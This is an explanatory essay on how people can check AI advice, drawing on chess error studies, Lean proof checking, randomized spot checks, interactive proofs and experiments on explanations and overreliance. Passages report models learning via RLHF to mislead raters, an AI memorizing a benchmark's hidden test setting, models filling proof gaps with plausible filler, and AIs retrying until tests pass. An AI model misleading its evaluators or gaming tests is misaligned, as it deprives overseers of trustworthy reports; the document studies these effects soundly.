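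### Mistakes measured against perfect play

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied only positions that the six-piece databases cover, instead of relying on engine scores. They defined a blunder as a move that worsens the player's result under perfect play, such as one that turns a win into a draw. After leaving out positions that were already lost, they had 24.6 million decisions from an amateur chess server and 880,000 from international tournaments. In the amateur games they concentrated on, each player had three minutes for the whole game.

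The study's main measure of difficulty is *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 15 of them throw away the win, the blunder potential is 0.75. A simple model fits the data fairly well. In this model, amateurs are about 15 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and tournament players about 100 times as likely. Amateurs would therefore blunder 6% of the time when half the moves are blunders and 38% of the time when 90% are, while tournament players would blunder 1% and 8% of the time.

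Anderson and colleagues then tested how well different facts predict mistakes. They took 600,000 of the amateurs' decisions, half of them blunders, and trained a program to identify the blunders, a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time when it used the difficulty of the position, and 73% when it used blunder potential alone. It reached 55% with only the two players' ratings and 53% with only the remaining time. Adding ratings and time to difficulty didn't improve the result. Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 did more to increase mistakes than 600 extra rating points did to prevent them.

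Skill still matters. A chess player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, because small advantages on each move add up over a game. When Anderson and colleagues compared decisions in the same position, ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, and time predicted them with 54%. But someone checking a single piece of advice should probably worry less about their general skill than about how hard the case is. The evidence comes from people choosing moves in very fast games with few pieces on the board, so it may not fully apply to people checking advice at leisure.

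Nobody can calculate blunder potential without knowing which moves are blunders, and a person who knew that wouldn't need advice. An engine could show the gaps between its top moves, but the person would have to trust the engine about how hard its own advice is to check. Outside chess, no such number is usually available.

### Signs of a complicated case

A non-expert can still judge roughly how complicated a case is by considering how many alternatives they have to rule out, how close those alternatives are, how far off the consequences lie, and whether one overlooked fact would reverse the verdict. Suppose an AI tells a couple renovating a house that only one of three sofas will fit through the door. They can check this with a tape measure. If it also tells them which heating system will cost them least, they would have to compare dozens of systems under different assumptions about fuel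 prices and winters to check the answer.

If the recommended system would halve the couple's bills, a rough calculation may be enough. If it would save 3%, a small error in the assumed fuel price could mean that another system is cheaper. This is Barthelemy's gap again, and an experienced heating engineer has a smaller *d* than the couple. When two options are that close, choosing the wrong one makes little difference and the couple can stop checking. But they need some evidence that the options are close, because two systems can also look alike to people who don't know how they differ.

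The couple can judge a paint colour by trying it on a patch of wall. If the AI recommends a sealant for a damp wall, the sealant may look good the next day even if moisture is collecting behind it. Such advice resembles the traps that Biswas and Regan studied, which look sound until someone searches far enough ahead.

Then the AI says that a wall between two rooms can come out. The only alternative is to leave it in place, so by the first sign the case looks simple. But if the wall supports the floor above, the advice is disastrous, and the couple may not know how to find out whether it does. If they missed something about the paint, they would only end up with a colour they dislike. Before relying on their own check, they should ask what single fact would make the advice wrong and whether they would recognise it. For the wall, they probably need a structural engineer.

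Osano (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics. Some ways of overseeing an AI's work take a small, bounded amount of effort, while others require nearly as much skill as doing the work. Osano concludes that students should delegate to AI only work they can verify independently.

Hesitation is another sign that a case is complicated. Anderson and colleagues found that amateur chess players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position. Presumably the players took longer because they didn't know what to do, and the extra thinking didn't cause the mistakes.

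### When a complicated case looks simple

These signs all depend on what the person notices. In the rook position from the first section, White moves a rook to b7 and then mates whichever of three squares the king goes to. If Black also had a queen on f3, a faulty adviser might still recommend the move. A beginner who tried the three king moves would find mate after each, as before. But Black would have a fourth reply, capturing the rook with the queen along the diagonal, and White should then lose.

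A beginner who overlooked the queen would not notice anything missing from this check. Overlooking a reply also makes the case look simpler, because there is one fewer to consider. The same oversight therefore makes the beginner's check incomplete and leads them to underestimate how hard the case is, so a quick, confident result may mean either that the case was easy or that they missed most of it. Chess offers some protection, because there are only three ways to get out of check: move the king, block the attack or capture the attacker. A beginner who goes through all three will find the capture by the queen. The couple with the wall have no complete list like this to go through.

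Anderson and colleagues found that stronger chess players blundered more than weaker ones in several common endings, though the researchers had expected skill to reduce blunders in every position. The mistakes weren't deliberate risks, because the players had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up, but the study doesn't explain what caused them.

AI makes it harder to tell simple cases from complicated ones because its answers sound equally confident on both. Osano compares it with a calculator, which is reliable at arithmetic and produces nothing outside it. Generative AI gives plausible answers across all of mathematics and doesn't indicate where it stops being reliable. A student who has found it right about routine integrals gets no warning when the next question requires choosing modelling assumptions.

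### How well people judge their own ability to check

People have some sense of which cases are hard. Anderson and colleagues showed visitors to chess forums pairs of positions and asked which one White had blundered in. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers, and 69% were right. A program that relied mostly on blunder potential got 79% right, though it had the advantage of data on which moves were blunders. Strong players may not be much better at this than weak ones. Stoiljkovikj describes an experiment by Hristova, Guid and Bratko in which players' ratings were only weakly related to how well they judged the difficulty of puzzles.

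People are less accurate about themselves. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, 2025) surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players from 22 countries, who had played for almost 19 years on average. The players put their true strength 89 points above their official ratings. A player who really was that much stronger would score about five points in eight games against an opponent with the same official rating. Only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed a year later, so the gap probably wasn't just ratings lagging behind improvement. The weakest players overestimated themselves most, and the strongest were about right.

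Knowing their rating doesn't stop chess players from overestimating how well they will do. *Unskilled and optimistic* describes an earlier study in which players predicted their scores before a tournament. Their predictions were too high on average, and weaker players were further off. The psychologist David Dunning argues that such results occur because people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to notice that they lack it.

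Complete beginners may be safer than people who have learned a little. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes work by Carmen Sanchez and Dunning in which people new to a task weren't overconfident at first but became so after a little practice. Sanchez's example of a beginner is a doctor just out of medical school, who asks a colleague when unsure. The chess survey can't show whether this happens in chess, because everyone in it already had a rating.

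Knowing what a check involves can also give people false confidence. Osano points out that mathematics students routinely learn to recite the formal definition of a limit but can't decide whether a particular function satisfies it. Such a student knows what an AI's proof about limits has to establish but can't tell whether it does.

None of these studies asked people whether they could check a particular piece of advice and then tested whether they were right. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 studies that used chess, published from 2023 to 2026. Most examined how people and programs evaluate positions and choose moves, and far fewer examined whether they can tell how reliable their own reasoning is. People who overrate their play probably also overrate their ability to check advice, but the chess surveys don't show by how much.

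## Carrying out a check and knowing its error rate

People who overrate their own judgement will also be too confident after checking advice, so it helps to know how often the check goes wrong. *False acceptance* is accepting wrong advice after checking it, and *false rejection* is rejecting correct advice. The strongest check is an exact external checker, such as a program that confirms a proof, followed by checking everything by hand, checking a random sample, and testing something that should be true if the advice is right.

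### Proof checkers

To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes both the claim and its proof in a formal language. The program rejects the proof unless every step follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. Barring a bug in the checker, if a proof passes, the formal claim follows from the axioms, however long the proof is.

One AI proof that Lean has confirmed is OpenAI's November 2026 disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are flat-sided solids in any number of dimensions. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, defines a polyhedron's diameter as the number of edges that is enough to walk from any corner to any other. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube, with six faces, three dimensions and a diameter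 of three, is exactly at this limit. Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's proposal in 2010 with a polyhedron whose diameter was 5% over the limit. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the number of faces and the number of dimensions is a limit for every polyhedron, and OpenAI's model proved that none is. The proof is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*), but someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is false can rely on Lean's check instead of reading it.

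Someone who checks a proof with Lean still has to read the formal statement. The conjecture was that one polynomial works for every polyhedron. If someone reversed the order of "one polynomial" and "every polyhedron" by mistake, the statement would be that every polyhedron has some polynomial that works for it, which is trivially true because any fixed number counts as a polynomial. Lean can confirm a proof of the reversed statement, but it can't check whether that is the statement the person meant.

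The same question arose in December 2026 over the invariant subspace problem. A *linear operator* moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling, as a rotation does. An *invariant subspace* is a line, plane or larger flat part through the origin that the operator maps into itself, such as the axis of a rotation. The problem is whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace (one that includes all its limit points) other than the origin and the whole space. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample by an internal Claude model, together with a Lean proof.

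Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof has no gaps, uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passed two external checkers. But Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine confirms that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. A separate document lists the differences, including that the Lean version builds the operator as a weaker kind of limit and that one estimate contains an extra factor of two.

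Outside auditors from Go Check Yourself therefore read the statement, replacing each definition with its contents until only terms from Lean's standard mathematical library remained (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). They confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert space. This mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in the 1980s for Banach spaces, a more general class. When the auditors deleted the condition "closed", Lean rejected the proof. It should, because the theorem is false without that condition. Every operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace if the subspace needn't be closed.

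Sometimes the formal statement covers only part of what people claim. In early December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, but the papers claim infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The formal statement may also be wrong. In January 2026, users of a Lean forum discussed a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. One of them, Tomas Skrivan, looked up the formal version of the problem that the claim relied on and thought it was incorrect (Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026)). If he was right, a correct proof of that statement would not have solved the problem.

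Comparing the claim with a statement that other people have examined reduces this risk. In August 2026 a team of AI agents at Anthropic wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, by Anthropic's count, so nobody is likely to read it all. But the theorem's statement is short, and a program confirmed that it matches the one in Lean's shared library.

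Checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsense proof that Lean displayed as correct. Two ways of evaluating the same piece of text in Lean gave different results, one empty and the other the whole text, and this contradiction could be used to prove anything. Lean's core, which checks the individual steps, was not at fault. The false proof used an extra axiom amounting to "trust the compiled code", which anyone would have seen by asking Lean to list the proof's axioms. The developers finished fixing the bug five days after the report.

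### Checking everything by hand

If there is no formal version, a person can check the whole argument. An argument that passes proves the claim, provided the person made no mistake. This works well for something as short as the Jacobian counterexample, whose formula is 216 characters long, but less well for long or subtle arguments. In January 2013 the mathematicians Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every operator on Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace. Within days someone found a gap in the proof. Cowen and Gallardo couldn't close it, and they withdrew the paper.

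AI can make gaps in a proof harder to notice. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proofs, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler, since a model has no reputation to lose. A human author who is unsure of a step may write less confidently there, which gives the reader a hint about where to check.

How often a hand check fails depends on whether the advice is right. Suppose a beginner checks all 900 lines of a mate in three and misjudges 1% of them at random. If the mate is unsound because of a single line, the beginner overlooks the refutation 1% of the time. If the mate is sound, they will wrongly think it fails in about nine lines, which they can quickly recheck. The main danger is that mistakes aren't random. A beginner who has forgotten that pieces can block an attack will miss every refutation that uses a block, however often they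 repeat the check.

### Random spot checks

Suppose an AI writes a conference schedule with 20 entries, one of which is wrong. An organiser who checks ten different entries at random will find the mistake half the time. If five entries are wrong, the organiser will find at least one of them 98% of the time. So if all ten are correct, the organiser has good evidence that the schedule doesn't contain many mistakes but weak evidence that it contains none. The entries also have to be chosen at random, because someone who always checks the first ten will never find a mistake in the eleventh.

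Spot checks are nearly useless for a claim such as "mate in three". If only one line out of 900 refutes it, a player who checks 30 random lines finds that line about 3% of the time.

Spot checks work much better when a single mistake affects many possible tests. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds described such a test for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices, A and B, gives 400 entries, each a sum of 20 products. If an AI supplies the answer C and one entry is wrong, a person who recomputes five random entries will find the mistake only 1.25% of the time.

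Freivalds' test instead uses a random column *t* of zeros and ones. The person multiplies B by *t*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *t*. If C is the correct product, the two columns always agree. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the AI gives 51 instead of 50. With *t* = (0, 1), multiplying by B and then A gives (22, 50), but multiplying by C gives (22, 51), so the person catches the mistake. With *t* = (1, 0), both give (19, 43), and the wrong answer passes.

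At least half of all possible columns expose a wrong product. Suppose C has a mistake in row *j* and column *k*. Changing the *k*th number in *t* from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in row *j* by the size of that mistake, so the results can't agree both before and after the change. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2. It passes five rounds, each with a new random column, with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that this limit holds however the AI chose its answer, because it can't know the columns in advance.

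The schedule and the matrix product each contain one wrong entry. Only one check of the schedule can reveal its error, whereas about half of the roughly one million possible columns reveal the error in the 20-by-20 product. Nobody knows how to make the flaw in a bad chess move show up in such a large share of possible checks.

### Tests of consequences

A person can also test something that should be true if the advice is right. An old test for multiplication is to add up the digits of each number until one digit is left. For 347 × 286 = 99,242, the first two numbers reduce to 5 and 7. Their product, 35, reduces to 8, and so does 99,242, so the answer passes. A pass proves only that any error is a multiple of nine. About one wrong answer in nine would pass by luck, but an answer with two digits swapped, such as 99,422, passes every time. A test can therefore have a low average error rate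 and still never catch a common mistake. Freivalds' test avoids this by using new random numbers in each round.

Software tests are also tests of consequences. They let some faulty programs through and can reject correct ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives evidence of wrong rejections. AI companies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports, to compare their models. The AI sees the report and the existing code but not the tests, and its solution counts only if it passes every test.

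OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which doesn't appear in the problem description, so a program that fixed the bug without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked things that weren't in the description. For example, one problem's description mentioned a single bug, but its tests covered three.

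The audited problems were chosen because models found them difficult, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the set would be defective. This is a lot, given that three experts had independently reviewed each problem in 2024 to remove such flaws. When an AI's program fails one of these tests, the test itself may be at fault.

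Passing was also less informative than it seemed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from later notes about the software. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants that bug fixed, but the pass is poor evidence that the model will fix the next bug, which won't have a published solution.

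Test results also become less reliable when an AI keeps trying until something passes. Suppose one answer in a thousand is right, and a test accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of a thousand answers, one right answer and about ten wrong ones will pass, so an answer that passes is right only about 9% of the time, even though the test rejects 99% of wrong answers. Something similar happened when Reddy M and Karmakar replaced their superficial judge with AI models, although an AI instructed to mislead the judge failed to raise its scores. To judge a single polished answer, a person needs to know how many others the AI discarded and what test it used to choose.

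### A review with known error limits

In computer science, an *interactive proof* is a procedure in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the answers. In the classical theory the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea to a person who questions an AI and sometimes checks an answer wrongly. Their main example is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts:

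1. The organiser fixes the claim "this schedule has no conflicts" and lists every requirement that it must meet. The schedule and the records of speakers and rooms stay the same during the review. If the AI changes the schedule, a new review begins.
2. The organiser chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and T, the number of rounds they have the time and attention for.
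3. The AI presents its case. The organiser picks something to check, such as whether a speaker named Lee can attend two sessions, and the AI points to the relevant entries.
4. The organiser compares the entries with the records. If Lee's first session ends at 10:30 and the second starts at 10:15, the check fails and the organiser rejects the claim. If the check passes, the evidence for the claim grows.
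5. The organiser accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ. If the rounds run out first, they reject it.

Rejection in the last step doesn't mean that the claim is false, only that it hasn't earned acceptance.

The amount of evidence depends on two numbers. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In practice, a false claim then passes with probability at most

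*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence *M* starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. For a round of Freivalds' test, *q* is 1/2. If the person is right 95% of the time, *q̄* is 0.525 and each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.9. With δ at 5%, the evidence has to reach 20, which takes five passes. Questions that only ask for clarification use up a round but add no evidence.

The first guarantee limits false acceptance:

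P(accept a false claim) ≤ δ

It holds whatever the AI does, even if it adapts its answers to earlier questions. If the claim is false, each check multiplies *M* by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄*, and otherwise reduces it to zero. The average value of *M* therefore never rises above 1, so *M* has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

The second guarantee concerns true claims. Let *a* be the lowest chance that an honest AI answers a question adequately, and let *K* be the number of passes needed to reach the threshold. If *K* is no more than T, then

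P(accept a true claim) ≥ *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₖ*c*ₖ, where *k* = *K*.

More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. The table assumes that *q* is 1/2, that the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, and that the AI always answers adequately.

| Checks to pass | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
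|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 60% |

Someone who is right 95% of the time on each of five checks may reject a true claim in almost one review out of four. To keep that rate below one in ten, they would have to be right about 98% of the time on each check.

The method also needs checks that are likely to expose a mistake. A schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements: one for each session's availability, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, which mustn't share a room or a speaker at the same time. If only one requirement fails, a random check finds it 1% of the time. For an organiser who is right 90% of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that 332 random checks have to pass before the evidence reaches 20. If the organiser follows hunches in four rounds out of five and chooses at random in the fifth, the number rises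 to 1,663, because hunches have no guaranteed chance of finding a mistake. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much less work.

The guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim. If an AI responds to each rejection with a new wrong version, and each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the organiser has about an even chance of accepting one of the first 14.

### Several small checks or one large one

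A complete check is best if the person can carry it out reliably, but Zhang and colleagues show that several smaller checks can do better if they are sufficiently easier to carry out. They compare two ways to check the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, both using the same total effort and the same exact calculator. The targets are to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and to reject a correct one at most 10% of the time.

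| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a correct product |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' test | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Multiplying the matrices would be an exact check if the person never made a mistake, but the example assumes that they make one about 6% of the time, and each mistake can let a wrong product through. With Freivalds' test, a wrong product has to pass five separate rounds. Four rounds would miss the first target, and six would miss the second.

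The advantage of small checks depends on how hard each method is. In the model, a person is more likely to carry out a check correctly if they put more effort into it, know more about the subject, and have less to read and keep in mind. Splitting a check into five leaves less effort for each part and creates five chances to reject a correct answer, so splitting helps only if each part is much easier than the whole. Multiplying the matrices meets both targets too when Zhang and colleagues halve its assumed mental load. Greater expertise can also remove the advantage. The difficulty figures are assumptions rather than measurements of people.

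The simulations used no human participants either. One AI model answered multiple-choice questions while a second questioned it and decided whether to accept the answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. When Haiku accepted an answer that Sonnet had never changed, the answer was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% in the other cases. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same questions, with the questioning model accepting 37% of wrong first answers and 73% of right ones. The questioning models didn't use checks with a known error rate or wait for the evidence to reach a threshold, so these results don't test the two guarantees.

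An earlier experiment gives some reason for caution about small checks. In this 2020 work by Saunders and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

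## Explanations, and what people do with them

People who can't check a recommendation, or don't have time to, often ask the adviser to explain it. An AI can highlight a sentence, list the facts that influenced it most, or write several paragraphs of argument. A good explanation shows where a mistake would be. But an explanation can also make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check, which does harm whenever the answer is wrong.

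### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They measure success by *complementary performance*, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Showing the person the AI's route through a maze can achieve this, because the person has to search the maze only when that route fails.

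Explanations that let people check an answer can make even a bad adviser useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person called Avery who sorts images into 1,000 categories and gets 80% right. The AI gets only 10% right, but its explanations always let Avery see which of its answers are right. Avery accepts those and sorts the remaining images alone, so together they get 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%. Without the explanations, Avery should ignore the AI and would get 80%.

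Researchers have mostly tested explanations that show what influenced the AI's answer. A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may report, for example, that the defendant's age counted most. This occasionally exposes a mistake. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, the doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. But most wrong answers come with plausible reasons. Fok and Weld describe a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. If an AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise, the highlights make the mistake look sensible. An AI may also give a bad reason for a correct answer, so someone who notices a bad reason still has to solve the problem alone.

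On this view, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. A printout of all the numbers inside a large statistical model would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone check a prediction. A proof helps people check an answer even if the AI guessed the answer and found the proof afterwards.

As evidence, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from 25 papers in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations.

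| | Person and AI together beat either alone | They did so, but also without the explanations | They did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed a check | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow a check | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five clear successes came from trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The failures included predicting income and share prices, detecting fake reviews, and treating sepsis. In 17 of the 21 failures, the explanation listed the features that had influenced the AI most.

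### Is the thesis true by definition?

Such a clean split deserves some suspicion, because Fok and Weld say that explanations make checking easier to different degrees, yet their table records only yes or no. They also presumably knew the results of the published experiments they were classifying. If a reviewer decides that an explanation allowed a check partly because people caught mistakes with it, no result can count against the thesis.

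A fairer test would have someone classify the explanations before anyone knows the results. The comparison between two uses of highlighted text comes close. Highlighting worked for factual questions and failed for film reviews, and the reason is clear without looking at the scores. A sentence saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to settle where he was born, but a reviewer who praises a film in one sentence may still dislike it overall. Another good test would be to check the prediction about the maze with three exits, that drawing one route shouldn't help but drawing all three should.

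The three results in the middle column pose a different problem, because they show that people can gain from an AI's advice without checking it. They come from experiments on judging the tone of texts, logical reasoning and classifying images. People working with the AI did better than either alone, even when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so Fok and Weld reasonably don't credit the explanations for the gain.

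Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. The AI gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the AI on the rest, they score 40% + 60% × 75% = 85%, more than either scores alone.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspect that something like this happened in a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, one of the five clear successes. People could question a language model before answering difficult multiple-choice questions. On factual questions, they sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. One would expect the opposite if questioning the model had exposed its mistakes, although people may ask more about harder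 questions. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern when the questions were about long stories that nobody had time to read. This seems to be the task listed in Fok and Weld's table, so that row may well be correct.

A weaker version of the thesis still holds. People can do well by copying an AI when they don't know the answer, but an explanation adds little unless it lets them check the advice. They do better than the AI alone only while they still know some things that it gets wrong.

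### Reasons for chess moves

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested whether suggested moves help chess players more when they come with reasons. Their 60 players knew the rules but were not experts. On each of three days, they played nine short endgames against Stockfish, from positions that White could win in fewer than five moves. They received help only in the middle three games, and the other six measured how well they played without it.

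One group never received help. Another saw the engine's best move highlighted on the board. A third group also read a reason for the move taken from the engine's scoring, such as the safety of the king or the number of moves available. For the fourth group, the reason could also be that the move captured a piece, gave check or led to mate.

Highlighting moves made no significant difference on its own, and neither did adding reasons from the engine's scoring. Players in the fourth group won more often than those who saw only highlighted moves and those who had no help. Das and Chernova also ranked each move among all the legal ones, and by that measure the fourth group did better than the players without help but not better than those who saw only highlighted moves.

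This fits Fok and Weld's thesis, since a beginner can look at the board and see whether a move captures a piece, but can't easily see whether it makes the king safer. The evidence is thin, though. Each group had about 15 players, and play didn't differ significantly between the two groups that received reasons. More importantly, the engine always recommended the best move, so nobody had a bad recommendation to catch. The experiment shows that some reasons can teach people to play better, which is different from helping them judge advice.

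On the first two days, players who read reasons from the engine's scoring were more likely than players without help to say they had improved, although they didn't play significantly better.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*). People who read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation were faster than people who read passages from Wikipedia, and about as accurate overall. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they tended to believe it. Si's team then had the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This made people less likely to believe the model's mistakes, but they still did no better than with the Wikipedia passages.

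Training can make wrong answers more convincing. AI companies train models partly by having people rate answers and adjusting the model to produce more of what they rate highly. A rater who doesn't notice a mistake rewards it. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect of this training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions about long stories and programming problems. Raters had between three and ten minutes for each answer. After the training, they approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were correct no more often. They accepted wrong answers about stories 24 percentage points more often than before, and wrong programs 18 points more often. Nobody had instructed the model to mislead anyone. Although the judges here were people, the effect resembles what happened when Reddy M and Karmakar selected programs with a superficial judge.

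*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that true arguments are more persuasive than false ones. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to defend a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

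When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the AI with the worse record was, if anything, more persuasive. True arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident of their own answer. But the questions were hard. People in an earlier trial got 47% right, slightly worse than chance, so most had little knowledge to test an argument with.

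### When people don't check

*Overreliance* means following an adviser's recommendation when it is wrong. It is easiest to blame on the person when they could have checked the recommendation quickly, as in the experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). The experiments used questions that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, and anyone who can add can check an answer in seconds.

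In the first experiment, 121 of 359 people answered seven such questions alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot. For each question, the chatbot was secretly set to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation. People opened the chat for about half the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. Including the questions where they didn't open the chat, they followed faulty advice on about 42% of the questions where it was available.

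| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, correct advice | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, faulty advice | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Receiving more faulty answers didn't significantly lower their confidence.

A later experiment by Shaw and Nave suggests that many of these people could have checked the advice but didn't. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice they read, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything. They still accepted more than half of the faulty advice. The experiment changed pay and feedback together,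 so it can't separate their effects.

An AI's manner also affects whether people believe it. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, had 477 people consult a health assistant that gave false information in either a chatty or a plainer style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found such claims more credible when the assistant was chatty.

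Liao and Sundar also tested a tool for checking whether evidence supported the assistant's answer. Some people had no tool, some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check before they could continue, and some could click it if they wanted. The icon alone didn't reduce trust, but clicking the button did. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked. These results are encouraging, but the assistant was always wrong, so a tool that made people distrust everything would have looked just as good.

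*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) found that reminding people to check the results of AI search engines didn't make them more likely to do so. People checked more when they already doubted the information, and less when it came from highly credible sources.

### When checking doesn't help

Some people check everything and still accept wrong answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right about half of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether people checked depended on the person, especially their trust in chatbots, and hardly at all on the question. When the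 chatbot used a warm style with emojis, the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer roughly doubled.

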